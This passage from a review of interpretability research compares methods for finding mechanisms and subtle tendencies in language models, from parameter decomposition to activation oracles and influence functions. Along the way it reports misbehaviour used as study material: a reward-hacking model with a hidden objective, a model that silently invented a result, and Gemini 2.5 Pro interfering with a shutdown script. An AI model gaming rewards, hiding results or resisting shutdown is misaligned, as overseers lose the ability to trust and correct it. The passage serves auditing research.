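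VPD can still miss backups. If A and B can each do a task alone, the method can give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. The output then stays the same whatever happens to B, and the importance loss is lower when B is left out. In the hedging example, where any three of ten parts are enough, VPD could similarly count three as important and leave out the other seven.

### What parameter decomposition has found

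In toy models with known mechanisms, these methods can recover mechanisms that are spread over several neurons or heads, share neurons with other mechanisms, or need more than one dimension. Other researchers have used the approach to identify induction heads in a small transformer trained for the purpose, and to decompose a single layer of GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices between the input and output embeddings of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the Llama models in AuditBench.

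The decomposition used only about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available, and an average of 205 of these were important at each position. Because the importance values are specific to each position, researchers don't have to group similar prompts first.

The original model's average loss on new text was 2.71 (lower is better). Keeping only the subcomponents that the method counted as important raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after about 8–12% of its training. A considerable part of what it learned therefore seems to lie outside the 205 or so subcomponents at each position, or in details that the decomposition gets slightly wrong.

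The best evidence that VPD finds distributed mechanisms comes from attention. In the model's second layer, one head puts most of its attention on the previous token, so someone searching head by head would probably label it the previous token head. But other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. VPD found one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights that together produce this behaviour, and both have substantial weight in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed their interaction, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head where it had been moderate or strong.

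VPD can describe a distributed mechanism more compactly when its parts are in one layer than when they are spread across many. Suppose 1,000 neurons in one MLP block each write 0.001v times their activity. Their combined output is v times a weighted sum of the activities, which a single subcomponent of the block's output matrix can represent. But if the mechanism is spread across 1,000 heads and blocks in different layers, VPD needs a separate subcomponent in every matrix involved. The researchers can group subcomponents afterwards, but their method considers only which ones are important at the same position, so it could fail to connect two steps of one mechanism that happen at different positions.

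VPD is also less likely to find weak, constant tendencies. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally. The frequency penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). In a batch of a million tokens, the penalty is about 20 units per token for a subcomponent needed on all of them, and about 10 for each token where it is needed if that is only a thousand tokens. The two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so VPD can find constant mechanisms if they matter enough, but a slight tendency towards cautious wording might matter too little to offset its penalty.

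Bushnaq and colleagues also tested what happens when the optimiser has longer to find the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant parts. They measured the damage by the *KL divergence* between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when the two are identical:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

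Certain combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts can therefore change the output drastically. Some of these parts may belong to mechanisms that VPD missed. But the optimiser can also combine a lot of harmless noise into one large effect, so the researchers don't consider complete robustness desirable. Compact proofs have a similar difficulty.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether they understood one subcomponent by editing it by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". The edit worked, though fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They say they chose this example because only a few subcomponents seemed to be involved, which makes it a poor guide to how well such edits would work on broader behaviors.

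### Training models to be sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI report *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. Averaged over their test tasks, the smallest adequate circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged performance on the task, which is evidence against large backups outside the circuit.

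*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Training a sparse model from scratch doesn't help with a model that already exists. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead made the attention of existing models sparse through further training. They added a gate to every connection between two positions in every head. A gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open is

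P(open) = σ(q · k)

Here q is the query at one position, k is the key at the other, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero, whereas ordinary attention can only make it small. Training minimises the expected number of open gates under the constraint that the model's loss stays at or below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above.

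In GPT-2 small, only 0.22% of attention connections stayed open, well under one per position in each head, and the average loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The sparse OLMo model also kept most of its performance on a range of standard tests.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a prompt where it has to continue a repeated string of letters. This took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than the original models'. For each model, the researchers reported results from whichever ablation method, zero or mean, gave smaller circuits, so the exact ratios depend partly on that choice.

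They also trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. A single edge in such a graph may represent influence carried by many attention heads. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution on an average edge. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads to examine, the researchers could also trace which features made those heads attend to "large", which a graph with frozen attention doesn't show.

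### What a sparse model says about the original

These circuits explain the sparse model, but the original may work differently. For example, in a toy experiment, Draye and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention connections. Both learned to add correctly. The sparse model first attends to the digits it has to add, then attends to the carry only when there is one. The ordinary model spreads information about each digit across all positions. Someone who studied only the sparse model would find a clean procedure for addition and could easily assume that the ordinary model used it too.

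The same could be true of the 9 heads that replace 61. The further training may have removed heads that contributed little, which would make the sparse circuit a simplified version of the original. Or it may have moved computation from many heads into a few, which would mean the original mechanism was distributed and the training changed it. We can't tell which happened from the number of heads alone.

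Further training could also remove a weak tendency altogether. If a model lost the earlier example's shift of 0.05 in log-odds towards adding a caveat, its average loss would rise by only about 0.0003 at each such choice, and not at all elsewhere. Draye and colleagues let GPT-2's average loss rise by about 0.02 per token, more than sixty times as much. They found it useful to add a second penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, but this too would be tiny for such a small shift. Before using a sparse model to study a tendency, researchers should therefore check that the model still has it to the same degree.

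Gao and colleagues connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, linear maps that translate activations between it and an existing ordinary model. They train the bridges so that a mixture of layers from both models still predicts text well. A researcher could then change a variable in the sparse model, translate the change and see whether the ordinary model's output changes as expected. But a bridge is also a learned map between activations and an explanation, so, like DAS, it could link unrelated directions in the ordinary model. It would be more convincing if the sparse circuit predicted the ordinary model's mistakes, or the effects of ablating particular heads in that model, on prompts that weren't used to train the bridge.

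Parameter decomposition and sparse training both still assume that only a few parts need to matter on each input. If 1,000 components in different layers contribute equally to a habit, parameter decomposition either incurs a penalty for each subcomponent it keeps or leaves out some of the habit. Sparse training might replace the habit's mechanism with a smaller one or remove the habit. To see how much the assumption matters, researchers could train versions of a model at several levels of sparsity and measure the same habits in each. A habit that weakens at much lower sparsity than others of similar importance to the loss would be a good candidate for having a widely spread mechanism in the original model.

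## Methods that start from behaviour, whole activations or training data

Circuit searches, sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition all produce a list of parts. If 1,000 components contribute equally to a behaviour, that list will be either very long or badly incomplete. Some researchers therefore start with the behaviour itself, with everything a model's activations contain at some point in a text, or with the training data that led to the behaviour.

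### Models that answer questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a row of placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the studied model's activation vectors, v, to the oracle's own vector, h, at each placeholder:

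h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can accept vectors from different layers. The oracle receives the whole vector, so the content it reports needn't come from only a few components.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds:

- *Questions about instructions.* The studied model has an instruction to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about its behaviour.
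- *Yes-or-no questions about a text.* These come from seven existing datasets and ask, for instance, whether a statement is true.
- *Missing text.* The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the passage that produced the activations. Any text can supply such examples.

None of the training examples used activations from fine-tuned models, but the main tests did. Other researchers had trained 20 models to play Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. With models that secretly follow a coded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

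Another test involved something closer to a habit. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and gave the oracle the difference. Using the oracle's descriptions, an AI investigator could identify the subject of the bad advice about as well as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A tendency that is equally active on every prompt remains after the subtraction, because the original model lacks it. But researchers need a copy of the model from before it acquired the tendency.

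### When the reader guesses

An oracle has general knowledge, so a right answer doesn't prove that it read the answer from the activations. It may instead recover the text of the prompt from the activations and reason from that text, a problem researchers call *text inversion*. For example, if a user proudly shares a bad poem, an oracle could guess that the model is inclined to flatter without detecting that inclination in the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks from earlier work, descriptions of activations add nothing to what the describing model could work out from the original text.

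To check for text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so recovering it couldn't reveal the person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for the open models answered questions about these facts correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, so they recovered a little information that wasn't in the prompt. The fine-tuned models may partly explain the low accuracy, since they answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

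Wrong answers are common too, and the oracles' answers rarely indicate uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced made-up and vague answers, mainly by improving the training questions. They used a language model to split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard for someone who had read only the first part, but answerable from the model's activations on that part.

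Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking a question several times and keeping an answer only when the samples agree. On the Taboo task, 46.6% of single answers were right. When the researchers required at least eight of ten samples to agree, 94.3% of the answers they kept were right, but they kept answers in only 19.4% of cases. The method therefore named the right word in about 18% of cases. An auditor who took the lack of an agreed answer to mean that there was no secret would miss most of the secrets.

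An oracle can also detect a tendency without reporting it. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was only 50% accurate, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

### Descriptions that a second model can decode

Activation oracles answer only the questions that researchers think to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two language models. A *verbalizer* turns an activation h into a short text z, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into a vector. Training minimises the average of

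‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The description has to carry enough information for the reconstructor to recover most of the vector. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, ordinary English takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so nobody has to label directions afterwards. The trained systems accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

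One test used the reward-hacking model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An AI investigator with the natural language autoencoder could discover that the model had learned about the flaws in how its answers were scored, even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help; they revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them. The natural language autoencoder's success is encouraging for finding tendencies, because the hardest part is often seeing what many small effects have in common. However, it did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the investigator found, and the output of one trained on a later layer didn't mention the scoring flaws.

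The training objective doesn't require a description to be true. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the general topic, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the text, since nobody knows the right answers for claims about a model's thoughts or inclinations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) reports that further training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that could fit a description, slows this increase.

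A weak tendency also contributes little to reconstruction. If a slight leaning towards caution accounts for 0.1% of the variation in the activations, describing it perfectly can raise the share of variation explained by at most 0.1 percentage points. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that, as training continued, reconstruction kept improving but the descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and about steps in mathematical reasoning. They suggest that details useful for reconstruction may crowd out details useful to an auditor.

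Bazzani and Mossing averaged a model's activations over a window of tokens before describing them. As with persona vectors, averaging brings out content that is present at every position. When a model had silently made up a result because a tool was broken, wider windows made the descriptions more likely to reveal this, until the window extended beyond the made-up passage. But averaging made the secret words in Taboo harder to find, because they were strongest at one position.

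A tendency consists partly of what a model would do in other situations, and activations from one situation may be little help in predicting that. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several activation-reading methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Content that a model cannot report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the contents that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated

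J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the final stream at the same or a later position. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into logits gives a list of words that the activation typically makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the *Jacobian lens*. Each word has a direction, and the *J-space* consists of the vectors that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

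This small part has a large effect on some tasks. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the activity along the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

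Some information doesn't appear in the J-space while the model is using it. The researchers had the model continue a passage with lines of similar length. It broke its lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly.

A tendency could guide a model's writing in the same way, so the absence of words such as "flatter" from the lens is weak evidence that the model has no tendency to flatter. Gurnee and colleagues say they aren't comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is enough. A harmful behaviour might become so automatic that it bypasses this part of the activations, and some concepts have no single-token name. But trained-in motives can leave traces in the J-space. In a model with the kind of hidden objective that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, the lens showed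 "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers to ordinary questions.

Content outside the J-space needn't be tacit, or impossible for people to describe. The model probably represents the length of a line, since it can use and report it, and a probe might find that representation. Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen3-8B guess the native language of an essay's author, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. For almost all of their 32 ways of asking, it guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. A second model can therefore describe some information that the first has but can't report. Gurnee and colleagues' results mainly show the limits of asking a model about itself, or of looking only for words it is ready to output.

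### Tracing a habit to training data

An *influence function* estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let θ be the model's weights, L(z) its loss on example z, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how that loss curves around θ. If m is any measurement of the model, the influence of z on m is

I(z) = −∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

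The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which moving the weights raises the loss on z. H⁻¹ adjusts for how much such a move would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and ∇m converts the change in weights into a change in the measurement. Adding one more copy of z to N training examples changes m by about I(z)/N.

For example, a model could have a single weight θ that learns the average of 1,000 numbers, which is 0. With the loss ½(θ − y)² for each number y, H is 1, and the influence of a new number 5 on the weight is 5. The estimated change in the weight from adding this number is 5/1,000 = 0.005, and the true change is 5/1,001 = 0.004995.

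This suits tendencies because m can be the average log-odds of a caveat over thousands of prompts. Researchers don't need a corrupted version of each prompt, and the tendency can involve any number of components. If 10,000 documents each raised those log-odds by 0.000005, together they would produce the shift of 0.05 that was hard to find with a circuit search.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). A small share of the training sequences accounted for much of the influence on a typical answer, but each sequence had only a small effect, so the models were not simply reciting a few documents. On average, influence was spread roughly evenly across the layers. When the largest model played an assistant that didn't want its developers to shut it down, many of the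 most influential sequences were science fiction in which an AI wants to survive. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences mostly just shared words with the prompt.

The estimate is much less exact for a language model than for an average. H is too large to invert, so Grosse and colleagues used a simplified version and counted only influence through the MLP weights. The formula also assumes that training ends at an exact minimum of the loss, which it doesn't. Bae and colleagues had shown in 2022 that influence estimates often disagree with the result of retraining a network without an example. The estimates are better at predicting the effect of a small adjustment to the trained network that keeps its predictions close to the original ones.

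Redundancy also makes it hard to trace a habit to individual training documents. If thousands of documents teach the same habit and a few hundred would have been enough, adding or removing one may change almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero even though the habit comes from the group. Researchers could test a suspected group by training a small model with and without it, but this takes a lot of compute and the small model may not learn the same habit.

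### How components respond to a shift in the data

*Susceptibilities* connect training data to components. Baker and colleagues introduced them in *Structural Inference* (2025), using *singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings fit the data about equally well. The researchers sample weights close to those of the trained model, favouring settings that fit the data. They then ask how a component's measured contribution would change if the data contained slightly more of something, such as computer code. In simplified form, and up to a constant factor,

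χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here φ is how much the loss rises when only that component's weights vary, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If changes to a head raise the loss on code more than on ordinary text, φ and ΔL rise together and χ is negative, while χ is positive if the changes raise it less on code.

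Baker and colleagues measured how each component of a transformer with three million parameters responds to each shift in the data, so they didn't need a cut-off to decide which components to keep. They arranged the responses in a table and looked for patterns shared by many entries. These patterns separated induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, from heads that deal with common fixed phrases. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon and colleagues extended the method to a model with 14 million parameters, where tokens with similar responses formed recognisable groups, such as grammatical patterns and mathematical notation.

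A shared pattern could reveal a tendency too weak to detect in any single component. Suppose 1,000 components respond equally to more cautious text, and the error in each measurement is ten times the response. If the errors are independent, averaging the measurements reduces the error to about 0.3 times the response (10/√1,000). But researchers still have to choose a shift in the data that corresponds to the tendency. These models are also far too small to have most of the tendencies that concern people in chat models.

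### Studying higher-level patterns

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should usually work from the top down. They regard AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly interacting parts produce patterns that no part has alone. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by listing what each neuron contributed. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a useful explanation has to be short enough for someone to understand. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would need such a large model.

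Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. After months of work, researchers found a group of components for one task, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which starts with patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model. Persona vectors are a similar approach.

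The argument about size is persuasive against short explanations of a whole model, but much less so against short explanations of one behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott also rightly warn that simplified explanations lose the unusual cases in which models are often most dangerous. But a description such as "this model is cautious" is simpler than almost any circuit and leaves out even more.

A summary of behaviour can also fail on new inputs. Suppose two models give cautious medical advice in every test, but one detects that someone might be harmed and the other detects only medical vocabulary. They will behave differently when a user describes a dangerous symptom in everyday words. A tester who knows how each model works can predict this, whereas one who has only the summary will discover it only by happening to try such a prompt. A direction found top-down, such as a persona vector, still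 needs causal tests.

Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic research is reductionist, arguing that a mechanism made of broad patterns is as real as one made of neurons. They also defend behavioural experiments, because unusual cases and patterns of failure can show which of several possible algorithms a model uses. On this view, starting from behaviour is often a good way to find a mechanism, and the main mistake would be to stop once a summary fits the behaviour.

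### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction during 2025. In March it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In December, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the wider change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering, and thought researchers could too easily spend years on methods that seemed insightful but weren't useful. Researchers could also now directly study behaviours that mattered for safety, because newer models showed them.

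The team now starts with a practical problem and a task on which it can measure progress. It tries simple methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and turns to more complicated ones if those fail. Rajamanoharan and Nanda took this approach in a study published earlier that year. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes interfered with a shutdown script to finish its task, which looked like self-preservation. Its reasoning suggested that it was putting the task first because the instructions were ambiguous. The researchers tested this explanation without needing a circuit. They stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the model stopped interfering.

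Measurable tasks would reveal when a method misses a known behaviour, however many components the behaviour depends on. They are less useful for finding a behaviour that nobody suspects, because nobody will have built a task for it. The simple methods can also fail, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Nanda and colleagues don't reject research on internal mechanisms, and they accept exploratory work if researchers eventually test its results on a concrete task.

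### Matching methods to misses

None of these methods replaces the others, because they address different kinds of miss and the evidence for them varies in strength:

| What a circuit search can miss | Methods that address it | Evidence for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms that averaging merges, or mechanisms used on few prompts | Grouping prompts; tracing a circuit for each prompt | Good for different tasks, mixed for variants of one task: Rai and colleagues' groups separated whole tasks but often not subtler differences |
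| Backups and counterweights | Ablating parts together; varying the strength of a signal | Good in GPT-2 small, weak elsewhere: Gong and colleagues found its known backup heads, but their method did only slightly better than chance in further tests |
| A variable spread over many parts | Distributed alignment search; parameter decomposition | Moderate: Bushnaq and colleagues found one attention mechanism shared by several heads in a small model, but alignment searches can support false hypotheses |
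| The right parts with the wrong description | Predicting errors; swapping activity that the description treats as equivalent | Good for rejecting descriptions: Mueller and colleagues' swaps showed that a carrying rule explains addition only partly |
| Content absent from a feature dictionary | Probes; activation oracles; natural language autoencoders | Moderate: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uncovered a hidden motive where sparse features didn't reliably help, but descriptions can contain inventions |
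| Information that a model uses but can't report | Probes; descriptions by a second model | Moderate: Bazzani and Mossing recovered facts about authors and books that the model reported less well from the text |
| A tendency that is active on every prompt | Persona vectors; comparing a model before and after training; averaging over many tokens | Good for strong or recently trained traits, weak for slight habits that developed gradually |
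| A tendency learned from many documents | Influence functions; susceptibilities | Indirect: Grosse and colleagues found widely spread influence in large models, while Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities only on a very small one |
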